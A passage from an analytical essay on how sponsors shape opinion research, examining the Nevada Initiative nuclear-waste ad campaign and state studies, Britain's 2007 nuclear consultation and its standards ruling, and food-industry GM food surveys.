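In January 1991 the American Nuclear Energy Council, an industry group, began funding a campaign called the Nevada Initiative. Stauber and Rampton (1995) are critics of the public relations industry, but their *Nevada Bets against Nuclear Waste* relies heavily on the campaign's own papers and quotes its plan at length. The campaign's designers included Kent Oram, a key adviser to Nevada's governor, and two political consultants. They proposed television advertisements as "air cover", local reporters hired to present the industry's side to other reporters, and a "scientific truth response team" of Energy Department scientists, whom Oram trained to answer critics.

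According to the plan, polls would "provide us a road map along the way". The campaign would first reduce worries about safety and, once opinion had swung, promote nuclear energy in general. The planners admitted that Nevadans had taken "a lifetime to build up fears and resentments". Polls could help the campaign choose its next advertisement but could not lead the industry to another site, because Congress had already ruled out the others.

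The advertisements began in October 1991 with a popular former sportscaster, Ron Vitto, as narrator. One showed a train ramming a truck that carried a waste cask, to demonstrate that the cask would survive. In others, Energy Department scientists explained that the waste could not explode.

Three weeks later the industry's pollsters measured the effect and called the results "not encouraging". Of the Nevadans they surveyed, 72.4 percent had seen the advertisements. Among those viewers, fewer than 15 percent said the advertisements had made them more supportive of the repository, 32 percent said less supportive, and 48.5 percent did not believe the advertisements. Of all respondents, 73.8 percent said they would vote against the repository, almost exactly the same share as before the campaign.

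The campaign reached nearly three-quarters of Nevadans but changed almost nobody's mind, since total opposition to the repository did not rise or fall. This result is more reliable than the 32 percent figure, which does not show that the advertisements turned a third of viewers against the repository. Most of the 32 percent were probably already opponents who used the question to say that the campaign had annoyed them.

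The pollsters told their client the truth because it needed accurate polls to guide its campaign. The cigarette makers' product researchers had been truthful for a similar reason. The client described the campaign less accurately in public. Ed Davis, the council's vice-president, told a state commission in televised testimony that the advertisements were strictly meant "to inform and educate the public".

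Other documents soon contradicted him. On 25 October 1991 Allen Keesler, the president of Florida Power, had written to the other members of the electricity companies' association. He complained that Nevada's politicians had frustrated the project, and he asked every company with nuclear plants to pay a special assessment for the campaign. He reminded his readers that the letter was confidential, but one of them leaked it to anti-nuclear groups, along with papers on the industry's strategy. Senator Richard Bryan of Nevada demanded that the energy secretary explain his department's role. Governor Bob Miller asked other governors whether companies should use their customers' money to persuade Nevadans to take waste that no other state wanted.

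Two Las Vegas disc jockeys then began to parody the advertisements with a character called "Ron Ditto". A restaurant advertised its tomatoes by claiming that one had survived being hit by a train. The council ended the campaign. In a June 1992 survey, 3.3 percent of respondents said the advertisements had increased their trust in the repository programme, and almost 41 percent said they trusted it less.

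The Energy Department was also blamed. In April 1991 the energy secretary had set up a task force on how the department could win public trust in its handling of nuclear waste, and witnesses at its hearings repeatedly brought up the industry's public relations. After two years the task force, having looked at the record, concluded that distrust of the department "is not irrational", though about nine years earlier the department had paid for research into an irrational phobia. Fear of radiation and distrust of the department are different attitudes, but the surveys in Nevada showed that they were closely linked.

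### Who studied the campaign

The best-known account of the campaign is *The Nevada initiative: A risk communication fiasco* (1993), a journal article by James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C.K. Mertz. They blame the campaign's managers for misunderstanding the controversy, for secretly trying to manipulate opinion and being found out, and above all for lacking the public trust they needed to speak credibly about risk. Stauber and Rampton quote the article at length and describe the three only as employees of an opinion polling firm.

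All three had also worked on Nevada's own research. The acknowledgments of Mountain West Research's *Yucca Mountain Socioeconomic Project* (1989) list Flynn as project manager, Mertz as a senior consultant and Slovic as the author of sections on how images of a place affect tourism. That work was still going on when the article came out. Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1993) reported results for the state project in *The Spring, 1993 Nevada State Telephone Survey* that May, five months before the article, and followed it with *The Autumn, 1993 Nevada State Telephone Survey* in February 1994. A catalogue record lists the Energy Department as the article's sponsor, most likely because its grants paid for the state project.

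An opponent of the repository had therefore been employing the scholars who wrote the standard account of its promoters' failure. That is a reason to check the article's claims, and the evidence supports the main ones. The tracking figures come from pollsters paid by the industry, and the results were bad for their client. The June 1992 figures on trust are weaker evidence, because that survey was part of the state's programme and asked people to report a change in their own views that nobody had measured. But in a later poll for the state, 10 percent of Nevadans said the advertisements had made them more supportive and almost 30 percent said less, according to WISE News Communique (1994), the bulletin of an anti-nuclear network. Those shares are close to what the industry's pollsters had found.

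Some of the state's researchers were easy to identify. *Perceived Risk, Stigma, and Potential Economic Impacts*, a study of how a repository might stigmatise Nevada, names the state's nuclear waste office as a funder in its acknowledgments.

### What Nevada's own studies found

Nevada hired the firm Mountain West Research in April 1986. By 1989 the team, which included social scientists from seven universities, had produced more than 100 documents. The planning group that directed the work included the state's nuclear waste office, counties, cities and two Native American bodies. Some of these communities were much less hostile to the repository than Las Vegas was.

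The researchers separated "standard effects", which any large construction project would have, from "special effects", which would come from people's fear of radioactive waste. For the standard effects, they estimated up to 15,000 jobs at the peak of construction and a cost to county and city governments of more than $500 million over 70 years, because tourists pay much of Nevada's tax while residents use most of its services. Mountain West Research weakened an argument its client might have liked to use by pointing out that population growth from any other source would cost the state money in the same way, unless it brought in more gambling revenue.

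The special effects were harder to study because nobody had ever built such a repository, so the team first asked people what they would do. When interviewers described a repository 100 miles from a community, about 40 percent of respondents said it would make the community less desirable for conventions, 50 to 60 percent said less desirable to visit, and 60 to 70 percent said a worse place to raise a family. In a later survey, people rated Las Vegas, then rated it lower after hearing that a repository would lie 90 miles away.

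With this method, the repository is the only new information respondents receive between their two answers, so they can easily guess what the interviewer is interested in. A tourist choosing a holiday has prices, weather and the casinos to consider, and may never think of the repository. The researchers acknowledged that the repository was still so poorly defined that people could not be sure how they would react to it, and that the answers showed present attitudes more than future behaviour.

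They therefore asked households in Phoenix, Arizona, what images came to mind when they thought of a place, and whether each image was good or bad. People with better images of a city were more likely to prefer it for a holiday and had visited it more often. People mostly associated a nuclear waste repository with danger and death. The researchers reasoned that Las Vegas could lose visitors if people came to associate it with the repository. About 10 percent of the Phoenix sample already mentioned nuclear subjects among their first six images of Nevada. These people had a lower opinion of the state and had visited it less often.

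The cause might run the other way, since someone who has never been to Nevada may know it only for its atomic tests. Mountain West Research reported another result, which was awkward for the state's case. People's associations with Las Vegas included almost no nuclear images, although the government had tested nuclear weapons in southern Nevada. Mountain West said this might mean that people think of the city and the state separately, or that the method was flawed.

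The team calculated that each one percent fall in spending by visitors, retired people and investors in Clark County, which contains Las Vegas, would mean 7,000 fewer jobs and $200 million less income a year by about 2010. It added that a loss of that size would be modest relative to the county's economy, which would probably have grown by 60 percent by then. It did not claim to know how large the damage would be.

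Other studies in the programme examined why Nevadans opposed the repository. *Trust as a determinant of opposition to a high-level radioactive waste repository* used data from a 1989 statewide survey. Expecting economic benefits did not significantly predict whether people supported the repository. Trust in its managers affected how risky people thought it was, which in turn affected their position. Mushkatel, Pijawka and Dantico (1990), in *Risk-Induced Social Impacts*, found that Las Vegas residents trusted the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission least of the federal agencies covered. People who trusted the federal government more saw less risk in the repository, while people who trusted the state and local governments more saw more risk.

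Mushkatel and colleagues concluded that programmes to shift opinion with information about safety would "have difficulty in being accepted" by these residents. They published this in a public report in September 1990, four months before the industry began to pay for the Nevada Initiative, so the industry could have read it first. It had little reason to dismiss the finding as hostile, since its own pollsters would soon reach much the same conclusion.

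### The review committee

The state also appointed a committee of ten outside experts to review the design, methods and findings of the studies. The geographer Gilbert White chaired it, and its members included the sociologist Kai Erikson, the anthropologist Roy Rappaport and the economist Allen Kneese. In an interim statement, the Technical Review Committee (1990) stressed that it was independent and purely advisory, and that Mountain West and the state remained responsible for the findings.

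The committee praised much of the work but doubted the "what would you do if" questions. It considered them unreliable guides to behaviour, especially in unfamiliar situations, and thought the image studies might do better. It also wanted more study of comparable past events, where researchers could observe what people had actually done. It thought the special effects might be far larger than any benefit from jobs, but could also be "small or of temporary duration", depending on accidents, press coverage and government policy.

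It also reported an early result of the Las Vegas survey that did little to help the state's campaign. People were very negative about the repository when interviewers asked about it directly, but ranked it very low among the problems that concerned them.

A later survey seemed to reverse this, but it had people rate each issue separately, which lets them call every issue important without saying which worries them most. In June 1992, Mushkatel and Pijawka interviewed 701 Las Vegas area residents for *Institutional Trust, Information, and Risk Perceptions* (1992). On average, residents rated the importance of solving the repository issue just under 9 out of 10, and they gave air quality, water quality, water supply and hazardous waste almost the same score.

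The same survey is an example of an opponent using a convenient event in its questionnaire. On 29 June, while interviewers were still telephoning, an earthquake of magnitude 5.6 struck about 12 miles from Yucca Mountain. The researchers enlarged the sample from 500 to 700 and added five questions for the 428 people they reached after the earthquake. About 90 percent agreed that the discovery of earthquake activity at the site should be a basis for dropping it. Almost 85 percent said yes to a question that began "In light of the earthquake" and asked whether the department should reconsider all the other possible sites nationally.

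These questions steer people toward the answer that Nevada's government wanted, and few people would say no to them in the week of an earthquake. Answers to the questions asked of everybody changed less. The share who called it extremely important to resolve the repository issue rose from 59.2 percent before the earthquake to 67.8 percent afterwards. With groups of this size, chance alone could produce a difference of about 7 points, so the rise is probably real but not dramatic. Mushkatel and Pijawka said they could not tell whether it would last.

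The state chose the committee's members and paid them $82,200 in the year to June 1989. The committee also had some stake in the project's survival, and it used part of its statement to argue against funding cuts. Still, its written doubts were public, and by its account the state and Mountain West had largely adopted its suggestions. The industry's plan for the Nevada Initiative had no comparable role for an outside critic.

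In November 1994 the members published *Socioeconomic Studies of High-Level Nuclear Waste Disposal* (White, Bronzini and colleagues, 1994) in a leading scientific journal. It called the Nevada investigations "unprecedented in several respects" and related them to the eventual public decision on where to put the waste. That autumn three of the members, Erikson, Colglazier and White (1994), argued in *Nuclear waste's human dimension* that the department had failed to take proper account of human behaviour and emotions. They proposed keeping the waste in retrievable storage while the government looked for something safer. A supporter of Yucca Mountain could fairly say that the reviewers had joined the debate, but they had been reviewing the studies for eight years by then, so their opinion may have come from the evidence.

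### The count of opponents

The state's surveys did not find many more opponents than the industry's, although they should have if the funding effect had shaped the main result. Las Vegas's main newspaper, the *Review-Journal*, later paid for a poll of its own, according to *Risk and Trust* (2002), a page from the Nevada public radio station KNPR.

| Date | Where | Who paid | Opposed to the repository |
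|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1980s | Las Vegas Valley | State, from federal grants | about 70% |
| November 1991 | Nevada | Nuclear industry | 73.8% |
| June 1992 | Las Vegas area | State, from federal grants | 74% |
| 1994 (reported) | Nevada | State | 69% |
| January 2002 | Nevada | Newspaper | 83% |

These surveys used different wording and covered different areas, so small differences between their results are not meaningful. But the state's figures are not higher than the industry's, and the newspaper's figure is higher than both. Opposition was so broad and steady that an honest pollster would have found it no matter who paid for the survey.

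A sponsor could still have got a different answer by choosing where to ask. In the small towns west and south of the mountain, such as Beatty and Amargosa Valley, Mountain West Research found only 13 to 35 percent opposed. Many people there had worked at the nuclear test site. In the communities to the east, which had lived downwind of the atmospheric tests, 42 to 51 percent were opposed. The industry could have published a truthful survey showing that most of the mountain's neighbours did not object. The state published these figures even though they did not help its case.

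A 2001 National Academies report supports the general finding, noting that people's reactions to nuclear waste were remarkably similar across places and research methods. The report is not fully independent of the Nevada work. It cites the state's studies, and Roger Kasperson, who had directed part of that research, sat on the committee that wrote the report, as a footnote discloses.

### Auditors examine Nevada's spending

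At the request of congressional committee chairmen, the General Accounting Office, which audits government spending for Congress, examined how Nevada used its grants. *DOE Needs to Ensure Nevada's Conformance With Grant Requirements* (1990) found that the state had spent most of its $32.3 million up to June 1989 properly, but about $1 million, or 3 percent, improperly. Up to $608,000 had gone on lobbying Congress and about $75,000 on suing the Energy Department.

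The state's defence was weak. Robert Loux, head of its nuclear waste office, told the auditors that the nuclear waste act allowed extensive contact with Congress. But in a memorandum of October 1987 he had described one law firm's work for the state as "clearly in the area of lobbying". When the department wrote a ban on lobbying into the grant agreement, Nevada struck it out and returned the document. The department did not accept the change but paid anyway.

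A further $96,000 was overspending on the social research itself. Congress had limited spending on socioeconomic studies to $1.5 million for the year to June 1989. Nevada appeared to stay within the limit only because it charged the fees of the review committee and two other advisers to a separate account. When GAO added those fees, the total came to $1,595,875.

The other $275,000 was money from one grant period that Nevada used for bills from the period before.

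A second audit, GAO's *Nevada's Use of Nuclear Waste Grant Funds* (1996), examined two public information contracts worth a total of $697,000. Some of the work had promoted the state's opposition to a national audience, although the act allowed the state to spend the money only on informing Nevadans. One contractor had made a videotape designed to influence a bill before Congress. Another project, which the state had funded since 1988 to inform its own citizens, proposed in 1993 to coordinate a national network of anti-nuclear groups with the support of Greenpeace. Nevada strongly disagreed with the auditors and said all the costs were appropriate.

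By then the Energy Department had recovered only about $75,000 of the $1,054,000 from the first audit. It had either allowed or decided not to pursue another $670,000, and had no record of any decision about the rest. It also rejected the recommendation to find out how much the state had misspent and seek repayment, because it did not consider this a proper job for the nuclear waste programme.

The auditors' findings show that the same office ran the research and the campaign against the repository, and paid for both from the same grants. The auditors examined Nevada's spending and did not judge whether its survey questions were fair, so their findings do not discredit the surveys. The Nevada Initiative was privately funded, and the public learned of its plans only because an executive leaked them.

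### Payment and control

Nuclear electricity companies were the original source of money for both programmes. They paid fees into the fund that financed Nevada's studies, and Keesler asked them for a special assessment to finance the advertisements. Judged by that source, the two programmes would look equally friendly to the industry.

The two studies differed in who controlled them. The industry's campaign managers chose the questions, decided who saw the results, and used them to plan their next move. In Nevada, the law required the Energy Department to pay for the research, and a court limited its say over it. The state and its local partners chose the subjects, outsiders commented on the drafts, and the results were published in numbered reports. The head of the state's nuclear waste office complained that Nevada had to get its money from the agency it was overseeing, and accused the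 department of using the grants to interfere. But the department had little influence on the findings. Requiring deployers to fund their critics may be a useful safeguard elsewhere, but it worked in Nevada only because the department could not choose the questions.

The federal government controlled the size of the grants. For the year to June 1989 Nevada asked for $23.1 million, and Congress, which had picked the site, allowed $11 million. For the following year Congress provided $5 million, of which no more than $1 million could go to socioeconomic and transport studies together, with another $6 million at the energy secretary's discretion. According to the review committee, the cuts virtually stopped the updating of local economic data, reduced the work on Native American communities and postponed a system for monitoring the repository's effects. Congress was worried about rising costs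 and how the state was spending the money, and the first audit later showed some basis for this worry. But the cuts reduced the research as well as the lobbying, and when funding depends on a yearly vote, the payer can end a study it dislikes without changing its questions.

Nevada had complete control over how it used the findings. The 1992 survey had asked which changes in the Energy Department, including greater public access and state control, would increase people's trust. In February 2002, as the energy secretary prepared to recommend the site to the president, the state sent the secretary a report by the Nevada Agency for Nuclear Projects that drew on the whole research programme. *A Mountain of Trouble* warns of "economic, social, and environmental devastation" in at least 44 states. In his covering letter, Loux says that no form or amount of compensation could make the project acceptable.

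The preface accuses the Energy Department of asking only how to make the project work and never whether it should go ahead. By 2002 the state's position was equally fixed, and no survey result was likely to change it. In 1990 the review committee had acknowledged that the public's fear might do Nevada little or only temporary harm. Later research may have made that less likely, but the state's summary presents the damage as an "inescapable conclusion". The acknowledgments thank White, Erikson, Flynn and Mertz for their part in the studies.

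## Britain's 2007 public consultation on nuclear power

The US Energy Department paid for Nevada's research but could not control it. In Britain in 2007, the department that wanted new nuclear power stations paid for a study of public opinion and helped write what participants read before they voted. A standards body later examined how the researchers and officials had prepared that material, so outsiders can see how a client's preference may affect what participants are told.

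### A promise and a court ruling

In its 2003 energy policy, the British government called the economics of nuclear power unattractive and proposed no new stations, though it did not rule them out. It promised "the fullest public consultation" before any decision to build. In early 2006 it consulted on energy for three months, and that July it announced that nuclear power had a role in the country's electricity supply.

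Greenpeace, an environmental group that campaigns against nuclear power, challenged the announcement in the High Court. According to Solicitors Journal's *Power hungry*, it argued that the 2003 promise had given people a legitimate expectation, which a court could enforce. Mr Justice Sullivan agreed. World Nuclear News reported in *Consultation ruled 'seriously flawed'* that he found crucial information about the cost of new stations and the management of their waste had become available only after the consultation. According to the summary of *Greenpeace Ltd, Regina (on the Application of) v Secretary of State*, a consultation is unlawfully unfair only if something went "clearly and radically wrong".

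The judgment dates from 15 February 2007, according to *Greenpeace Wins its High Court Bid* (2007), a note by the barristers' chambers Monckton Chambers, and *Greenpeace v. Secretary of State for Trade and Industry* in The Climate Litigation Database. The standards body's text wrongly dates it to September 2006.

The judge had ruled on the consultation, not on nuclear power itself. Ministers accepted the ruling and promised to consult again, but Tony Blair, then prime minister, said, "This will change the consultation, this won't affect the policy at all". Paul Dorfman, a University of Warwick researcher and a leading critic of the exercise, quotes the remark in *Nuclear consultation*.

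The second consultation opened in May 2007. The government's preliminary view was that letting energy companies build new nuclear stations would be in the public interest. Stating a view was reasonable in itself, since people can respond more easily to a definite proposal. But in July, with the consultation open until October, the new prime minister, Gordon Brown, told MPs that "we have made the decision to continue with nuclear power". In early September Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and other environmental groups withdrew, saying that the government had already made up its mind.

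### Nine meetings on one Saturday

On 8 September 2007, a total of 949 members of the public attended meetings in Belfast, Cardiff, Edinburgh, Exeter, Leicester, Liverpool, London, Newcastle and Norwich. The government called the exercise "Talking Energy" and described the meetings as deliberative events, because participants discussed information before giving their views.

The client was the Department for Business, Enterprise and Regulatory Reform (BERR), known until June 2007 as the Department of Trade and Industry. Another government body, the Central Office of Information, managed the contract. The research firm Opinion Leader recruited participants to match the make-up of the population, ran the meetings, and was responsible overall for designing and drafting the handouts, reference sheets and slides. It made the videos jointly with the two government bodies and a production agency.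 Opinion Leader did not help write the consultation document discussed at the meetings.

Deborah Mattinson, a co-founder of the firm, was also Brown's personal pollster. Greenpeace complained that the firm had not declared this link. The government replied that it had chosen the firm through a thorough tendering process, and the standards body did not find against the firm on this point.

Participants voted with handheld pads, and the organisers showed them the results during the day. They said whether they agreed that tackling climate change was a critical challenge for the UK, and whether nuclear stations "could make an important contribution" to cutting its carbon dioxide emissions. Two matching statements covered energy security. Participants also rated how concerned they were about safety and new nuclear waste, and how satisfied they were with the arrangements for dealing with each.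 The main question was whether, "in the context of tackling climate change and ensuring energy security", letting energy companies invest in new nuclear stations would serve the public interest.

World Nuclear News' *UK public has its say on nuclear energy* gives the results.

| Answer | Start of the day | End of the day |
|---|---|---|
| Very or quite concerned about safety and security | 87% | 83% |
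| Very concerned about safety and security | 61% | 53% |
| Very or quite concerned about new waste | 90% | 90% |
| Very concerned about new waste | 69% | 60% |
| Agree that companies should have the option to build | no vote | 44% |

On the main question, 44 percent agreed, 37 percent disagreed, 18 percent neither agreed nor disagreed and 1 percent did not know. If these 949 people had been a simple random sample, chance alone could have produced a gap of nearly 6 points, so the 7-point lead is barely enough to show that supporters outnumbered opponents in the country. The true margin of error is probably wider, because people who have talked at the same table all day influence one another.

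According to Greenpeace, participants discussed the main question in the morning but voted on it only at the end of the day. The vote therefore cannot show whether the day raised support, lowered it or left it unchanged.

The question's opening clause about climate change and energy security may also have affected the answers. Dorfman (2007), in *Problems with the Nuclear Consultation*, pointed out that the government was drawing on research that had found more support for nuclear power when people saw it as part of the answer to climate change. Richard Wilson of Involve, a body that promotes public participation, said that the organisers could just as easily have begun the question with uncertain costs and health risks. With nearly a thousand people in nine rooms, the organisers could have measured the clause's effect at little cost by dropping it for half of the participants, in a split-ballot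 test.

Greenpeace also made a weaker objection, that the benefits of nuclear power appeared as statements to agree with and the drawbacks as questions about how concerned people were. People do find it hard to reject a claim that something "could" help, although about a fifth did. But asking people how concerned they are assumes some concern, so if those questions influenced them at all, it was against nuclear power.

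The falls in strong concern are harder to interpret. Before the second vote on waste and safety, the organisers asked each table to list its worries and then to think about what would reassure it. Some people may have become calmer because they had learned something, and others because they had spent half an hour or so thinking about reassurance. One participant who had gone to the Newcastle meeting undecided wrote that such questions suggested the government was looking for a way to market its policy. Greenpeace quoted several complaints like this from participants in Cardiff, Edinburgh, London and Newcastle. These people had chosen to complain, so their comments do not show what most of the 949 participants thought.

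### Three disputed statements

Greenpeace had first complained on 14 September 2007, six days after the meetings. In October it submitted a fuller, 33-page complaint, objecting to nine of the ten handouts (Greenpeace, 2007). Some of its objections are slight, such as one to the use of green for nuclear power and renewables and blue for fossil fuels. Others are factual and can be checked against what was known at the time.

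One reference sheet listed as an advantage of nuclear power that it was "substantially cheaper than wind generation (particularly off-shore)". Greenpeace called this "simply untrue", citing mainly the government's 2003 judgment that wind and biomass were "potentially" among the most cost-effective ways of limiting carbon emissions in the longer term. That judgment was four years old and about the future, and by January 2008 the government considered nuclear power one of the cheapest low-carbon technologies.

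Neither side had much evidence. *Electricity Generation Nuclear Power 2007*, a presentation by the University of Sussex's Sussex Energy Group, described the economics of nuclear power as "still very clouded in uncertainty". Nobody had finished building any of the leading reactor designs, and the project in Finland faced delays and rising costs. Another reference sheet gave the cost of nuclear electricity as £31 to £44 per megawatt hour, while Greenpeace cited a government document that put it as high as £65.50. The organisers had presented a disputed forecast as a fact, which was misleading even if the forecast was reasonable.

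It is uncertain how many participants read the reference sheet. In a press release a year later, Greenpeace described it as a document given to those who attended. But Greenpeace's complaint quotes a woman at the Cardiff meeting who said the reference sheets "were not made available to us", although she had asked for them. She also thought they were by far the most balanced material.

The carbon figures were also disputed. Participants read that existing nuclear stations saved 5 to 13 percent of the UK's annual carbon dioxide emissions, assuming that a mix of gas and coal would otherwise have generated the electricity. Greenpeace countered with an estimate by the Sustainable Development Commission, the government's own advisory body, that replacing the existing stations with new ones would cut emissions by only about 4 percent from their 1990 level. Most of the difference is probably because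 the commission assumed that the new stations would replace mainly gas, which emits roughly half as much carbon dioxide as coal for the same electricity.

The figure was defensible because the handout stated the assumption behind it. But the commission's estimate was at least as relevant to a decision about stations that would open around 2020. According to Dorfman, participants received that estimate late in the day, halfway down page 17 of a handout.

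Greenpeace's case was strongest on waste. Participants read in a handout that the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management, an independent advisory body, had recommended burying the country's existing waste deep underground. They then read that the government believed "new waste could be managed in the same way", and later voted on how satisfied they were with this proposal.

The committee had looked at whether its options could accommodate waste from new reactors, and its chairman, Gordon MacKerron, wrote to a newspaper in January 2006 that it had "concluded that they could". Greenpeace reprinted the letter in its complaint, although that conclusion helped the other side. But MacKerron added that new waste raised different political and ethical issues and needed a separate assessment. In March 2007 the committee went further and warned that nobody should read its position as providing "any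 solution" for waste from new stations. The organisers knew or could easily have found this out, and by leaving it out they made it look as though the committee shared the government's belief. To judge the plan, participants also needed to know that no country had yet opened a deep repository for spent fuel.

### What the standards board found

The Market Research Standards Board published its decision in October 2008. The board enforces the code of the Market Research Society, the British industry's professional body, and Opinion Leader was bound by that code at the time of the meetings. Rule B14 requires researchers to do what they reasonably can to avoid leading respondents "towards a particular answer". The board reasoned that deliberative research carries a special risk of bias because the researchers supply the information, so the materials they give participants must be accurate, balanced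 and comprehensive. It then asked what Opinion Leader had done to ensure this.

The firm had arranged several checks. Officials from both government bodies reviewed drafts, a Citizens Advisory Board met three times, and 30 members of the public attended a trial run. The board and the trial participants mostly judged whether the material was easy to understand and use, though the board also had to comment on bias.

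The closest scrutiny came from stakeholders selected by another agency, including environmental groups, nuclear and energy companies, trade unions, government bodies and one academic. They received early drafts of the written materials and discussed them at a workshop three days later, where they had to say whether the drafts were fair and represented their views accurately. They then had four days to send written comments, and Opinion Leader told them what it would change.

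Those who had attended the workshop then received revised drafts, still not final, and had five days to comment. Their comments went to the department, BERR, whose officials decided how to respond and proposed amendments. Opinion Leader approved the amendments in team meetings or by telephone without having seen all the comments. If an environmental group had objected at this stage that a page was one-sided, only officials of a department that had already declared its preference would have been certain to read the objection.

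The board thought it reasonable for the firm to rely on stakeholders to spot errors in subjects they knew, and to regard BERR as the best judge of technical comments. But the firm had not seen the comments, so it could not know whether they were all technical. It also could not rely on stakeholders to check everything, especially as they never saw the final drafts. Where a statement cited an easily available source, the board thought the firm should have looked it up or asked someone independent of the client to do so. Otherwise the firm could not tell whether an amendment reported the source or only BERR's interpretation of it. The board considered this especially important because the research was meant to test the client's own view.

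The firm had also kept no audit trail recording each change to the materials, who had asked for it and why. The materials went through many drafts, and small edits that each look harmless can together bias a text. The board argued that without this record, Opinion Leader could not judge the edits' combined effect.

Finally, nobody at the firm had checked before the meetings whether the materials, taken together, were fair. Greenpeace's complaint contained an editing error of its own. Its passage on who pays for waste still included the drafting note "Need to extract top lines from subsidies report to counter this."

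The board concluded that the firm had broken rule B14 and that this was "not a minor or trivial breach". It also judged that several pieces of information were inaccurate, misleading or unbalanced, and created "a material risk of respondents being led towards a particular answer". The board did not identify these pieces of information, so it is unclear whether they included the claims about wind, carbon and waste.

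### How far the finding goes

Greenpeace's *Official ruling* (2008) said that the polling company had "fixed" the consultation, but the board made no finding that anyone had meant to mislead. Rule B14 concerns the steps a researcher takes, and a firm can break it through carelessness. The board described a risk that the materials would lead people. It did not establish that the materials had changed any votes, which would have required a comparison group with better materials. Its procedure covered the research firm but not the department, which had made the last round of amendments. The board upheld the complaint in only one respect, and the government counted four other complaints that the board had rejected.

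The Market Research Society's finding is more credible than the same criticism from Greenpeace because the society had little reason to be hostile to Opinion Leader. The firm was in the same industry and, according to Greenpeace, had entered the society's awards that year.

Opinion Leader rejected the Market Research Society's criticism. Its chief executive, Viki Cooke, said that the society was not "competent to assess these new forms of deliberative engagement" and that the project had been "sound and fair". Daily Research News Online's *Nuclear Bust-Up for MRS and Opinion Leader* (2008) also reports her view that Greenpeace had made up its mind before the project began, which was true of Greenpeace and equally true of her client, the government.

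Cooke was right that the method was new, and the board conceded that the society had no guidelines on preparing materials for it. But her argument does not refute the finding, because a researcher can keep a list of changes, check a source or read the final version without a theory of deliberation. A pollster whose client edits an ordinary questionnaire needs to take the same precautions.

The board imposed a mild sanction, formally telling the firm that it had broken the code and requiring it to correct the process that had led to the breach. By then Opinion Leader had left the scheme. Bain (2008), in *Agency chief talks regulation (or lack of it) for deliberative methods*, quotes Cooke as saying that the firm had not renewed its membership because it had long thought the code did not suit the range of its work. She supported draft guidelines that Involve, a consumer body and others were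 preparing, which might lead to a separate code for deliberative work.

### The decision stands

The government had made its decision nine months before the board reported. BERR's *Meeting the Energy Challenge* (January 2008) concluded that companies should have the option to build nuclear power stations, and that the government had now held the fullest public consultation. After the board's finding, the new Department of Energy and Climate Change said that the meetings "formed only one component of a wider massive consultation" and that the consultation's outcome stood. Research Live's *UK government stands by nuclear policy after MRS code breach* also quotes a spokesman blaming a "lack of clarity within the marketing industry" about how to do deliberative research. That explanation omits the role of BERR's own officials in the final drafts.

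The department's main point, that the public meetings were a small part of the process, has some force. The government had received about 2,700 written responses and had held other meetings for local authorities, companies, unions and people living near nuclear sites. BERR had also said that the consultation was "not a referendum" and that it gave more weight to arguments than to numbers. John Sauven, the head of Greenpeace, replied that the public meetings were a small part of the process only "if you think the public is a small part of a public consultation". They were the only part designed to reach a cross-section of the population, while the written responses came from people who had chosen to write.

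BERR said that it had used the meetings to find out what worried the public, and the materials could affect those findings even if the votes are disregarded. Someone who has read that energy companies will pay for their waste is less likely to ask who pays if a company goes bankrupt.

BERR acknowledged that concerns about nuclear power "do not arise from a lack of knowledge", which is more than many promoters of the technology had conceded. In response to these concerns, it promised a clear strategy for waste, more resources for the nuclear inspectorate, and a law to make operators set aside money for decommissioning and their share of waste costs. But participants had already read in a September handout that the government had decided on such a law. According to Participedia, a catalogue of public participation exercises, it is difficult to gauge how far the meetings influenced policy.

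The finding created a legal risk for the government. In November 2008 the law firm Berwin Leighton Paisner warned BERR that further court challenges could delay the nuclear programme by a year or more if the department kept giving the impression that the outcome was "a foregone conclusion" (Daily Research News Online, *MR Case 'Could Spark More Challenges' to UK Nuclear Plans*, 2008).

Greenpeace also wanted to know whether BERR had put pressure on the standards board during the 13 months the board took to reach a decision. It had no evidence of pressure, and the board did rule against the department's contractor. In May 2008 Greenpeace asked for the department's correspondence about the complaint, but the department refused, saying disclosure could harm "the effective conduct of public affairs". In June 2010 the Information Commissioner, who oversees access to official records, ruled on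 a set of requests for papers about the same complaint. According to ICO's *Department of Energy and Climate Change* (2010), he decided that the department had handled them under the wrong law and ordered it to release the information or give a valid reason for refusing.

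## Surveys and public debates on genetically modified food

Genetically modified (GM) food comes from plants or animals whose genes scientists have altered directly, for example by giving maize a bacterial gene that protects it from insects. Promoters, opponents and universities all polled people about GM food within a few years of one another, which makes it easy to see how a sponsor can influence the answers. A telephone pollster has only a few minutes with each person, not the whole day that participants in the 2007 nuclear meetings spent with material British officials could edit, so the sponsor's best chance to influence an answer is the wording of the question.

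### The food industry's questions

The International Food Information Council (IFIC) is a group in Washington that the food industry funds to inform the public about food. In 1997 it began surveying Americans about what it called food biotechnology. It repeated the survey in February and October 1999, with about 1,000 telephone interviews each time.

Support fell between the February and October 1999 surveys, as Croasdale (1999) reported for a newswire. The share of people likely to buy a food such as a tomato if biotechnology made it taste better or fresher fell from 62 to 51 percent. For produce that needed fewer pesticides, the share fell from 77 to 67 percent. The share who said that the use of biotechnology would make them more inclined to buy a cooking oil with less saturated fat fell from 57 to 42 percent.

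GMWatch (2002), a website that campaigns against GM crops, quotes two of these questions from the council's questionnaire. In the first, the council asked how likely people would be, "all things being equal", to buy tomatoes, potatoes or similar produce "modified by biotechnology to taste better or fresher". In the second, it told people that biotechnology had "enhanced" the plants that yield cooking oil, described an oil with less saturated fat, and asked how the use of biotechnology would affect their decision to buy it.

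GMWatch calls the questions loaded, with some justification. Both offer a benefit and mention no drawback, and "all things being equal" invites people to set aside price and safety, although the debate was about safety. Someone who says yes may simply want a better tomato. The council could have checked this with a split-ballot test, asking half the sample about the same tomato produced by ordinary breeding. The difference between the two halves' answers would have measured how much people minded genetic modification.

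The question is sensible for a seed company deciding which tomato to develop, since shoppers do choose tomatoes by taste. It is a poor measure of whether Americans accept GM food in general, but the council's publicity used the results that way. GMWatch's *Engineering acceptance of GM* reports the council's 2003 announcement that "a growing majority of Americans support the benefits of food biotechnology". Hardly anyone opposes a benefit, so support for the benefits is weak evidence that people accept GM food.

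The press release on the next survey, IFIC (2000), announced a "brighter consumer outlook" after "a slight dip last fall". Between October 1999 and May 2000 the figure for better taste had risen from 51 to 54 percent, and the figure for fewer pesticides from 67 to 69 percent. Both rises were within the margin of error for samples of about 1,000. The "slight dip" had been 11 points on the first question and 10 on the second. The release gave the council's real percentages, but a journalist without the February 1999 figures would have thought that opinion had recovered, when it had regained at most about a quarter of what it had lost.

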